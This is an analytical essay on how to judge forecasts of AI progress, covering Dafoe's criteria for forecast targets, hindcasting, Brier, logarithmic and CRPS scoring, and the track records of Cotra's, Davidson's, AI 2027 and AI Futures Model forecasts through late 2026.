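Dafoe's 2018 agenda lists six properties of a good forecasting target. An example of a target is that METR will publish an estimate by 31 July 2027 that some AI model has a time horizon of at least 167 hours, about a working month, at 50% reliability.

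Dafoe wants targets to be relevant, meaning they indicate an important economic, security or technical achievement. The example is relevant because an AI that completes month-long software tasks could take over large parts of AI research.

A target should also be an accurate indicator. Dafoe wants the target, Y, to be very likely if the important event, E, has happened or is near, and very unlikely otherwise. Suppose E is the arrival of AI systems that can run most research projects unaided, and a forecaster thinks it has a 30% chance of happening by the deadline. Suppose also that METR's estimate has a 90% chance of passing 167 hours if E happens and a 10% chance if it doesn't. Passing that mark would then raise the forecaster's belief in E to 79%. But METR's tasks are mostly ones that a computer can check, so a model might pass without having a researcher's judgement. If the chance of passing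 without E is 50%, belief in E rises only to 44%.

The target must be well specified too. Dafoe borrows a test from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, in which a clairvoyant should be able to answer the question without asking what it means. The example fails this test if METR revises its estimate, publishes only a range or publishes nothing. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), worried that METR would have more or less given up measuring time horizons by 2027, because longer tasks cost so much more to build. The question should specify which estimate counts and what happens if there isn't one. The guidelines in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) likewise mark a question down if the relevant information might come out only after the deadline.

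Targets should be uncertain in the near term, because we learn little when an event with a 1% chance doesn't happen. One measure of uncertainty is entropy:

H(p) = −p·log₂(p) − (1−p)·log₂(1−p)

The entropy of a yes-or-no question is 1 bit at a probability of 50% and 0.08 bits at 1%. The example does well on this measure. The longest time horizon in November 2026 was about a working week, so a working month is about two doublings away. A model would reach it in early July 2027 at METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, or at the end of 2027 at the long-run doubling time of 196.5 days.

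Dafoe's fifth criterion is that targets should be "epistemically temporally fractal", meaning that skill at predicting near-term targets should be evidence of skill at predicting distant ones. This is more likely if the same causes drive both. The example meets this criterion if compute and algorithms raise time horizons to a month and beyond. But if the next two doublings come from a one-off gain in reinforcement learning, a forecaster who is right about July 2027 may have no particular insight into 2035.

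Finally, each target should add information that the others don't. Adding a two-week time horizon to the example would add little, since any model that reaches a one-month horizon has also reached two weeks. Forecasts of the leading developers' research compute and staff would be more useful. If the time-horizon forecast then fails, readers can see whether the forecaster was wrong about the inputs or about their effect.

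### Accuracy on data the forecaster hasn't seen

An equation with enough parameters can fit almost any history, so the forecaster should test it on data not used to fit it. Leaving out one language model at a time, as Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues did, checks whether the equation can fill gaps in the record, because the remaining data include later models. To check whether it can forecast, the forecaster has to fit it to data from before a chosen date and test it on later data, as in the hindcasts of solar panels and other technologies.

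An input model needs two kinds of hindcast. In the first, the forecaster uses the inputs that developers actually had, which tests the production function alone. In the second, the forecaster has to predict the inputs too, as in a real forecast. A model can do well on one and badly on the other. Suppose the time horizon grows in proportion to compute, and compute quadruples. A forecaster who uses the correct elasticity of 1 but expects compute to triple will predict a time horizon that is 25% too low. A forecaster who also expects compute to triple but uses an elasticity of 1.26 will be almost exactly right, because 3^1.26 is about 4.

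The model should also beat a simple trend that uses data up to the same date. A common measure is

skill = 1 − (model's average error ÷ trend's average error)

If the trend is off by 0.5 doublings on average and the model by 0.4, the model's skill is 0.2 (1 − 0.4/0.5). A skill of zero or below means the input data have not improved the forecast.

### Calibration and scoring rules

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events she considers 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Checking this takes many forecasts. If ten independent events each have a 70% chance, anywhere from five to nine of them could easily happen. Noticing that the true rate was 60% rather than 70% would take about a hundred such forecasts, and more if the events all depend on the same growth in compute.

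Calibration isn't enough. If 30% of AI milestones arrive on time, someone who gives every milestone a 30% chance is well calibrated but has no idea which ones will arrive. Good forecasts are also sharp, meaning that their probabilities are close to 0% or 100% when the evidence allows. Scoring rules assess both qualities, as *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021) explains. The two best known, for an event with a stated probability p, are

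Brier score = (p − y)²

logarithmic score = −ln(probability given to what actually happened)

where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit the first to Glenn Brier, who in 1950 wanted a score that a dishonest forecaster couldn't game. The forecasting site Good Judgement Open uses the Brier score, and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score.

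Both are strictly proper, which means that forecasters get the best expected score only by stating what they believe. For the Brier score, someone who believes the probability is q but states p can expect a score of

(p − q)² + q·(1 − q)

Any difference between the forecast p and the forecaster's actual belief q makes the expected score worse. The plain distance between p and the outcome y doesn't have this property. If a forecaster believes an event is 70% likely, her expected distance is 0.42 if she reports 70% and 0.30 if she reports 100%, so this score rewards exaggeration. Counting how often she picked the right side of 50% doesn't encourage exaggeration, but it treats forecasts of 51% and 99% the same.

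The table scores two invented forecasters on five AI milestones.

| Milestone | Happened? | Cautious forecast | Brier | Log | Bold forecast | Brier | Log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 60% | 0.16 | 0.51 | 95% | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| B | Yes | 60% | 0.16 | 0.51 | 95% | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| C | No | 40% | 0.16 | 0.51 | 5% | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| D | Yes | 60% | 0.16 | 0.51 | 90% | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| E | No | 70% | 0.49 | 1.20 | 99% | 0.98 | 4.61 |
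| Average | | | 0.23 | 0.65 | | 0.20 | 0.97 |

The bold forecaster did better on four of the five milestones and has the better Brier score. But her logarithmic score is much worse than the cautious forecaster's, and even worse than the 0.69 she would have got by saying 50% every time. Nearly all of it comes from her mistaken 99% forecast for milestone E. The logarithmic score for that forecast would have been 6.91 if she had said 99.9%, and infinite if she had said 100%, whereas the Brier score for a single forecast can't exceed 1.

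Waghmare and Ziegel point out that proper scoring rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, so the choice of rule should depend on how people will use the forecasts. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) suggests the logarithmic score for alarm systems in which overconfidence could cost lives, and the Brier score where overconfidence is less dangerous. A government that uses a forecast to judge how long it has to prepare is closer to the alarm-system case.

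Many AI forecasts are about dates, which call for the continuous ranked probability score:

average distance from forecast to outcome − ½ × average distance between two random draws from the forecast

Suppose a forecaster considers 2028, 2030 and 2032 equally likely, and the milestone arrives in 2029. The score is 1.67 − 0.89 = 0.78 years. Someone who was certain of 2030 would score 1 year. This score equals the sum of the Brier scores for every possible deadline, so scoring can start before the milestone arrives. If 2028 ends without it, the forecaster's one-in-three chance for 2028 already has a Brier score of 0.11.

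### Independent parameters and other functional forms

A model can score well on all these measures while inputs grow as they always have, then fail when that growth changes. To judge whether it will fail, we have to look at how the forecaster built it.

How well a comparison with data tests a model depends on where the model's parameters came from. Whitfill and colleagues combined the return on training compute in the Llama and Qwen models with METR's time horizons to estimate how fast algorithms improve. Their estimate was within the range that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had found from pretraining losses. This is some evidence for the model, because the two sets of data are largely separate. In the version where the return falls as compute grows, Whitfill and colleagues chose the returns to research effort, λ/β, to make the predictions match past time horizons as closely as possible.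 A good match with those time horizons is therefore not a test of the model.

The conclusions should also hold under a different functional form. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill use the number of published papers as the input and get central estimates of λ/β above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. If AI labour can replace compute, progress on fixed hardware would therefore accelerate. But if research effort is a Cobb–Douglas function with a weight of two-thirds on compute, λ/β has to be multiplied by one-third, and all the central estimates fall below 1. The data are the same in both cases, so a forecast that reports only one of these conclusions mostly reflects the choice of formula.

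Ho and Whitfill also warn that Jones wrote his equation for economies in which inputs grow by a few per cent a year, so it may be badly wrong about the effects of a sudden, enormous increase in researchers. The economist Phil Trammell has proposed a version in which the current quality of software limits how much extra research can achieve at once, but this version is harder to estimate.

Erdil and colleagues compare two equations, one in which each unit of research has its own random shock and one in which all research done at the same moment shares the same shock. They report that the choice between them substantially changes the estimates of λ, β and their ratio.

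### Predicting the effect of changing one input

Policy questions are usually about one input. A government considering chip restrictions wants to know what would happen to AI progress if compute grew more slowly and everything else stayed the same, and a good historical fit can't be used to answer that.

In *The Probability Approach in Econometrics* (1944), the economist Trygve Haavelmo gave the example of a car tested on a flat, dry road. The test can reveal a very accurate relationship between the pressure on the throttle and the car's top speed. That relationship is good enough for driving on that road, but it doesn't explain how the engine works, and it may fail as soon as any part of the car changes. Haavelmo said that such a relationship has little "autonomy". The laws of friction and thermodynamics have much more autonomy, because they describe parts of the mechanism whatever the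 other parts are doing.

The same problem arises in a production function. Suppose the true relationship is

growth of output = 0.4 × growth of compute + 0.5 × growth of labour

and labour has always grown half as fast as compute. Compute grows at a continuous rate of 100% a year and labour at 50%, so output grows at 65%. A model that uses only compute, with an elasticity of 0.65, fits this history perfectly. Now a chip restriction cuts the growth of compute to 50%, but companies keep hiring as before. The model predicts that output will grow at 32.5%, whereas it actually grows at 45%.

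If investors lose confidence instead, and companies halve the growth of both compute and hiring, the compute-only model is exactly right. Whitfill and colleagues defend leaving out labour on the grounds that the same investment pays for both inputs. This argument is reasonable for a funding slowdown but much weaker for an export rule.

External changes, such as the Chinese chip restrictions, can test a production-function model. Publishing a forecast of the effect before the change would be a much harder test than explaining the effect afterwards.

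### Forecasts of events without precedent

AI systems have never taken over AI research, so there is no past case for testing forecasts of what happens next. When *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020) reviewed the evidence on which forecasting methods work, there were few proper forecasts about AI, so it relied on evidence from technological and long-term forecasting instead.

Readers can still ask for intermediate predictions. A useful one should change our beliefs about the long-range question when we learn the answer. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, measure this with the value of information, which is the expected fall in entropy:

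value of information = H(p) − q·H(p₁) − (1−q)·H(p₀)

Here p is the current probability of the long-range event, which becomes p₁ if the intermediate answer is yes and p₀ if it is no, and q is the probability of a yes. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 40% chance that AI will automate all coding by 2030. She would raise this to 60% if METR's estimate passes a working month by July 2027 and lower it to 20% if it doesn't. She considers the two outcomes equally likely. The question is then worth 0.12 bits, out of an initial uncertainty of 0.97 bits.

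Such questions are hard to choose. Dai and colleagues had eight language models write intermediate questions for 293 prediction-market questions, then measured how far the market's probabilities moved around the time each answer became known. Even the best models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, only narrowly beat a baseline with random timing. Newer models may do better, but the result is a reason not to trust an intermediate question just because it sounds relevant.

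Forecasters should also state the conditions on their forecasts. Whitfill and colleagues' forecast applies only if AI systems that do research don't cause runaway progress. This condition is fair, but it could also be used to excuse any forecast that turns out too slow. To prevent that, forecasters can say in advance what evidence would show that the condition had failed, and how likely failure is. If the chance of failure is 40%, the forecast has only a 60% chance of applying.

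Published code lets other people find mistakes and try their own assumptions. Erdil and colleagues released theirs, and Whitfill and colleagues built a website where anyone can enter a different path for compute. A dated record of revisions shows whether forecasters changed their minds because of new evidence or because they had found an error. In December 2025, Kokotajlo listed some evidence that would change his forecast. He would expect full automation sooner if AI revenue at least quadrupled in 2026, and later if it no more than doubled.

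### Models with guessed parameters

AI Futures Project acknowledges that only some of its model's parameters are based on data and that the rest are "intuitive guesses". It argues that people who forecast without a model have to make similar guesses but leave them unstated. With an explicit model, critics can see each guess, change it and check whether the forecast changes. The model also shows which arguments deserve the most attention, and forecasters can update it when data arrive.

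The project's revisions support this defence. The team found two mistakes in its earlier model that nobody could have found in a hunch. The model implicitly assumed that software improvements don't get harder to find, and it had a bug in the way it estimated how much AI would speed up research.

One objection to these models is that they make guesses look like measurements. Suppose the time until a milestone is proportional to the product of three guessed parameters, each of which might be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. If the errors are independent, the product is uncertain by a factor of about 3.3. A central estimate of five years then has a range of about 1.5 to 17 years, even though the model gives a specific month and year.

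Running the model thousands of times with different parameters produces a range of dates, but every run uses the same equations, so the range leaves out uncertainty about the equations themselves. The project's revisions show how large that uncertainty can be. Changes to the model moved its median date for full coding automation by roughly three to five years, more than the new data did. One version of the earlier model gave a 50% chance that a "superhuman coder" would arrive by a certain date, and the revised model gives a 9% chance for the same date. Eli Lifland, another co-author, put his own median at mid-2032 rather than the model's late 2030, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes and for data shortages that the model leaves out.

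These problems are a reason to distrust the exact date, but not to return to unstated guesses, because leaving a guess unstated doesn't make it more accurate. A forecaster with little data can publish the dates that several sets of equations produce, say which guesses change those dates most, and round the answer to a period such as "the early 2030s".

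## How input-based forecasts have fared

People were forecasting AI from trends in computing power long before anyone wrote a production function for it. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec compared computers with the human brain and predicted artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, for 2010. In 1999 he moved the date to 2040, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*. His first forecast was wrong. Most later forecasts name dates that haven't arrived, but we can already compare the inputs they assumed with the actual inputs.

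### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report combined an estimate of the compute needed to train a transformative AI with a forecast of how much would be available. She estimated the requirement for the algorithms of 2020. Nobody could measure this, so she used several biological comparisons, or "anchors", including the computing capacity of a human brain and all the computation animal brains have done over evolution. She weighted these guesses and combined them into a single probability distribution, which left some chance that no amount of compute would be enough.

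She then projected the supply:

largest affordable training run = spending × FLOP per dollar

requirement in a later year = 2020 requirement ÷ efficiency gained since 2020

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors estimates the chance of transformative AI by a given year as the probability that the largest training run a developer could afford by then would use enough compute to produce it. Her median was about 2050.

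Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares her growth rates with later Epoch AI estimates that John Crox compiled in 2025. In the table, the assumed growth in training compute is the assumed growth in effective compute divided by the assumed growth in efficiency.

| Growth per year | Assumed | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | About 2.8× | 3.6× |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3× | 3.0× |
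| Effective compute | 3.6× | 10.7× |

Algorithmic progress accounts for about three quarters of the error in Cotra's forecast, measured on a logarithmic scale. Her projections of spending and chip prices were close, even though she made them before the boom in data centres. She did not account for training runs getting longer.

Her rate of algorithmic progress came mainly from *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. The paper found that the compute needed to match a 2012 image classifier halved every 16 months, which is 1.7-fold progress a year. She lowered this to 1.3-fold because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not for a transformative AI that doesn't exist yet. That adjustment explains about 30% of the error in her algorithmic rate. The rest came from the image-classification figure itself, which was a poor guide to progress in language models.

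Cotra wrote that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on them than on any other main component. Nostalgebraist noticed at the time that the estimate relied on one paper about image classifiers. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster than she had estimated, though he had two more years of data. He also objected that the model used single values for such rates instead of ranges. Partly for that reason, the model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely.

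Critics had concentrated on the anchors, which mattered less than the growth rate of effective compute. Astral Codex Ten puts the gap at about twelve orders of magnitude. Effective compute takes 22 years to grow that much at 3.6-fold a year and 12 years at 10.7-fold. A tenfold error in the compute requirement would move the date by less than two years at the slower rate.

Cotra's error was therefore mostly in the projected supply. Her estimate of the compute AGI requires, which serves as the production function in her model, remains untested, because nobody will know the true figure until someone builds AGI. The "later estimate" of algorithmic progress is also uncertain. Across the 1.8- to 6.3-fold range that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues found, twelve orders of magnitude would take 9 to 15 years.

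### Davidson's full takeoff model

Davidson's 2023 model kept Cotra's approach and added AI systems that speed up research. With his own settings, it predicted full automation of the economy around 2040. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* reports a later median of 2045 from simulations that varied the parameters. According to Open Philanthropy, which published the report, AI would go from automating 20% of cognitive work to all of it in about three years.

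Crox reran the model with Epoch AI's newer figures. The estimated growth in effective compute rose from about 2.5-fold to about 12-fold a year, and the forecast date for full automation moved from 2040 to about 2030. His aggressive scenario put it in 2026 and his conservative one in 2035. The aggressive scenario is almost certainly wrong, since less than a month of 2026 is left.

Simple arithmetic almost reproduces the new date. On a logarithmic scale, 12-fold growth is 2.7 times as fast as 2.5-fold growth, so the 17 years from 2023 to 2040 shrink to a little over six, giving 2029. Astral Codex Ten puts the original and new growth rates at 3.6-fold and 10.7-fold, which gives 2032. The model's elaborate treatment of automation and investment evidently affected the date much less than the growth rates did.

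Training compute grew faster than Davidson expected, which is an error in a projected input. Algorithms also improved faster than he expected, but this error is harder to classify because his model calculates algorithmic progress from research effort. Either companies put in more effort than he projected, or each unit of effort achieved more. Crox replaced the calculated rate with an observed one, which improves the forecast but doesn't show which explanation is right. Finding out would require rerunning the model with the research inputs that companies used after 2023.

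### The dispute over AI 2027

In April 2025 AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a fictional company develops a "superhuman coder" in March 2027 and superintelligence within the year. One of its supporting models started from METR's time horizon at 80% reliability, which was then about 15 minutes. The model extended the trend to the task length at which an AI could do all of a leading company's coding. Lifland estimated this length at ten years of human work, while a colleague estimated six weeks. The model then moved the forecast earlier to account for AI's help with improving algorithms, and assumed that compute would keep contributing at a constant rate.

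In June 2025 the pseudonymous physicist titotal published a long critique of the model and its code. His main target was a curve to which the forecasters gave 40–45% of the probability. On this curve each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the last, so n doublings take

T₀ × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ 0.1

where T₀, the first doubling time, is 4.5 months. As n grows, the total approaches 45 months. The time horizon therefore becomes infinite after less than four years, whatever its starting value. The table shows how long it takes to reach six weeks of work, before any allowance for AI's help.

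| Starting time horizon | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% faster |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 45 months | 29 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 206 months | 45 months |

Cutting the starting point by a factor of 60 billion delays the milestone by only about 15 months on the accelerating curve. The forecast date therefore depends little on the present state of AI and mostly on the assumed 10%, for which the forecasters had offered little evidence and no range of uncertainty.

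Titotal also showed that another accelerating curve, with the same number of parameters, fitted METR's 11 data points equally well. That curve predicted a time horizon of a few months in 2030, when the forecasters' type of curve was already infinite. When he ran the model backwards, it implied that research a few years earlier had been slower with AI assistance than it would have been without AI, which contradicted the forecasters' own estimates.

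The authors paid titotal a $500 bounty and traced the last problem to a bug. Their code interpolated the speed of research between 1.1 times normal in 2025 and 8.5 times normal at the superhuman coder. They had meant to interpolate only the part above 1. Halfway along, the two methods give

√(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06

1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87

The faulty version therefore greatly overestimated AI's contribution during the transition. Fixing it moved the median date nine months later. With Lifland's parameters, all the corrections together, including those from another critic, Peter Johnson, moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

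The forecasters defended the accelerating curve itself. They argued that an AI that outperforms people on tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, so if a finite amount of effective compute can produce such an AI, growth must at some point be faster than exponential. They also rejected the test with a tiny starting value. They held that the doubling time depends on how capable AI already is, so anyone who lowers the starting point should also lengthen the first doubling time.

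Both replies are reasonable, but neither establishes the rate of acceleration. The argument from infinity can't show that the acceleration has begun, or that it is 10% per doubling rather than 1%. The second reply makes the forecast depend on how the doubling time changes with capability, which can hardly be estimated from 11 data points.

Later data don't settle the dispute over the curve. A constant doubling time implied a time horizon of about 1.6 hours at 80% reliability a year after publication, and the accelerating curve implied about 1.9 hours. METR's figure reached 3 hours in April 2026, so progress was faster than either curve implied, even though titotal considered the model too aggressive. But the two curves differ by much less than the error in a single METR estimate, so the result gives some evidence about the growth rate but almost none about whether growth is exponential.

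### How the AI Futures Model's dates moved

AI Futures Project's December 2025 model put full coding automation about three to five years later than its predecessor did. The project attributed much of the change to lower estimates of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding. In a reply on the project's blog, one of the model's developers said he was eager for real data on those speed-ups because it would test the model.

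The milestone is now called the Automated Coder. A company has one when it would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved their forecast dates earlier again in both *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

| When published | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| Before April 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
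| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The April revision rested partly on new data and partly on judgement. After METR improved its task set and measured new models, Kokotajlo and Lifland shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 respectively. Kokotajlo also changed the function itself, because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him so much that he lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder needs from three years to one. That threefold cut removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new doubling time, out of a total shift of roughly a year and a half.

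By August the authors had lost confidence in that threshold, since it was unclear whether any finite time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder. They gave most weight instead to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. In their simplest version, uplift minus one doubles at a fixed rate until uplift reaches 20. Kokotajlo's estimates were a current uplift of 2 and a doubling time of five months:

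log₂(19 ÷ 1) × 5 months = 21 months

That gives May 2028, but the current uplift is very uncertain. A METR study found 1.04 to 1.2, which METR considered too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. An internal survey at Anthropic gave an average of 4. The formula gives spring 2030 with an uplift of 1.04, and May 2027 with an uplift of 4 and a doubling time of 3.5 months derived from Anthropic's surveys.

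The researchers also tried a third method, based on revenue, and found it encouraging that all three gave similar dates. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same people chose the parameters for each method and acknowledged that they might have unconsciously leaned towards their existing views.

In August, Lifland's 80% range ran from June 2027 to October 2070. Brendan Halstead, the third author, gave a range of January 2027 to January 2050. Kokotajlo's range was much narrower, from January 2027 to April 2030.

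### The surprise of November 2026

METR's report on Anthropic provided the data on speed-ups that Lifland, Halstead and colleagues had wanted. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), they inferred from its estimates that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been below 4% even in Kokotajlo's distribution, the team's most aggressive. In the team's reproduction of the *AI 2027* scenario, the speed-up reached 1.7 only around April 2027, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report. On this measure, progress was five months ahead of the scenario, which many people had dismissed as too fast.

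The new forecasts are for a later milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, at which a company would prefer an all-AI research staff to the best human team working without AI. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the forecasters, had given it a 50% chance before 2029. All the forecasters now expect it in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Their methods give different dates for the researcher milestone.

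| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |
| Recent growth in research taste, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Uplift gained per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's figures on which R&D tasks AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Employees' own estimates of uplift, extended exponentially | Mid-2028 |

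The first method deserves the least weight. It discards more than 96% of the runs from Kokotajlo's distribution and treats the rest as the truth, even though the 1.7 is inferred from METR's guesses. Suppose METR's report was five times as likely if the true speed-up was at least 1.7 than if it was smaller. The probability of a speed-up that large would then rise from 4% to 17%, not to the 100% the method assumes. METR also said that it wouldn't be surprised by overall progress between 1.3 and 3 times the old rate. If AI caused 80% of the change on a logarithmic scale, its contribution was between 1.2 and 2.4. At 1.2, the model's failure would look much smaller.

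Also requiring the runs to show a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026 made the dates later, because most runs with a high value in November had been growing even faster than that.

Lifland and colleagues considered wrong parameters and wrong equations as possible explanations for the model's error. One of their leading explanations concerns AI coding just short of the Automated Coder level. They described the analysis as highly preliminary and reached no firm conclusion.

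I think an error in the function is more likely than an error in the inputs alone. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, and the model is meant to calculate how much AI of a given ability speeds up research. The December revision had lowered its estimate of that speedup. But the inputs may have contributed, since the August version still used input series from the previous December, which the authors admitted were rough.

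Measurement is another problem. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that quantitative measures were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later revised this to about 75%. A critic quoted on the blog Second Thoughts pointed out that uplift (AI's effect on research) was by far the weakest of these measures, at only 17% of the prediction. Within nine months, uplift had gone from far behind the scenario to well ahead of it. It may have grown that fast, but the first assessment used earlier estimates of uplift and the second used METR's judgement about one company, so some of the change may come from the difference in measurement.

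Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, drew a weaker conclusion from the same evidence, putting the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He agreed with the direction of the revision but thought some people were overreacting to one report, which mostly confirmed what the companies had been saying for months.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the forecasts with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, time horizons inferred from capability scores were 33 times as long as those OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. The *AI 2027* scenario was too high by a factor of more than 100. If the OpenAI gap stayed at 33, ability on real work would trail the benchmarks by five doublings, or about 18 months at METR's latest rate. But Naam reports that this gap grew between June and October.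 That is more serious, because it would mean that ability on real work is growing more slowly than the benchmark trend, and forecasts that extend that trend would become less accurate every year.

### Forecasters who used no such model

To be worth using, an input-based model has to predict better than informed people do without one. A survey by the website AI Digest provides a useful comparison for 2025. Most of its 421 participants were fairly junior AI professionals who expected rapid progress. Epoch AI published the results.

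| Question | At the start | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
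| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, especially for RE-Bench and FrontierMath, though some participants were helped by seeing the result from OpenAI's o3, which raised the best FrontierMath score to 24% around the time of the survey. The forecasts of wider effects were worse. Participants gave a 60% probability that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for cybersecurity, 30% for biological and similar weapons, and 65% for autonomy. All three ratings rose, so the average Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% each time.

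About half of the revenue error came from an old starting figure. The survey gave $4.7 billion, which included OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but the figure for the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting point. The rest of the error came from underestimating growth, which was nearly fivefold. Forecasters can start from an old figure or underestimate growth whichever input they use.

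Participants who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well over one year as those who expected it later, so the results were little help in judging whose ten-year forecasts were right. Cotra came third, although her 2020 median for transformative AI now looks too late.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared forecasts by several groups, and his own, with about 18 months of AI progress. He found that superforecasters (people with excellent records on geopolitical questions) and the general public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts underestimated it by less. Only the leaders of AI companies were generally too optimistic. Developments they expected in six months tended to take between six and 18 months.

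In 2025 Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI scored 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined yearly revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies reached $100 billion in July. The largest miss was in a December 2024 survey, in which more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of the Prize problems in September 2026. Todd had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7%.

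Todd says his forecasts of progress were too slow partly because he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the faster one that began in 2024. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last. An input model that included the growth of reinforcement learning might have helped, but the models of the time didn't include it.

Todd's scoring has a bias that he doesn't correct for. In October 2026, he could identify forecasts for December that were too low, because AI had already passed them, but not any that were too high, because those still had two months to come true. His early count therefore overstates the share of forecasts that were too low. This bias can't explain misses as large as those in mathematics, but it affects the claim that almost everyone erred in the same direction.

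*AI 2027* did better than most forecasts that didn't use an input model. As of August, its authors estimated that AI was progressing at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. But the scenario underestimated revenue. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Nobody tested the input models and the human panels on the same questions at the same time, so their accuracy can't be compared fairly.

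### How few independent tests there are

Cotra's and Davidson's growth rates and the forecasts by Todd and the panels were all too low because methods improved faster than expected, especially after developers began training models to reason. Since most of these misses share that cause, they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent misses would be. Suppose one forecaster gives each of five milestones a 60% chance, another gives each 40%, and all five happen. The results favour the first forecaster by 1.5⁵, or 7.6 to 1, if the milestones are independent, but by only 1.5 to 1 if all five depend on the same breakthrough.

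Some forecasts have been too early, so it would also be a mistake to bring every date forward. Moravec's forecast of 2010 was far too early, and so was Crox's aggressive forecast of 2026. In 2025, the AI Futures team found errors and moved its dates later. It then moved them earlier in each of its three updates in 2026.

Spending and chip prices proved much easier to project than algorithmic progress, but the evidence covers only one period.

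The production functions themselves have barely been tested. The compute requirements in Cotra's and Davidson's models remain untested, and the AI Futures Model's account of how AI speeds up research has been tested only once, against a figure that METR partly guessed and can't fully document in public.

The next test should come by the end of 2027, but it may be hard to score because it depends on whether a company would rather lose its human researchers than its AI systems, and no company is likely to make that choice openly. The forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows development, and OpenAI has already paused some of its training twice in 2026.
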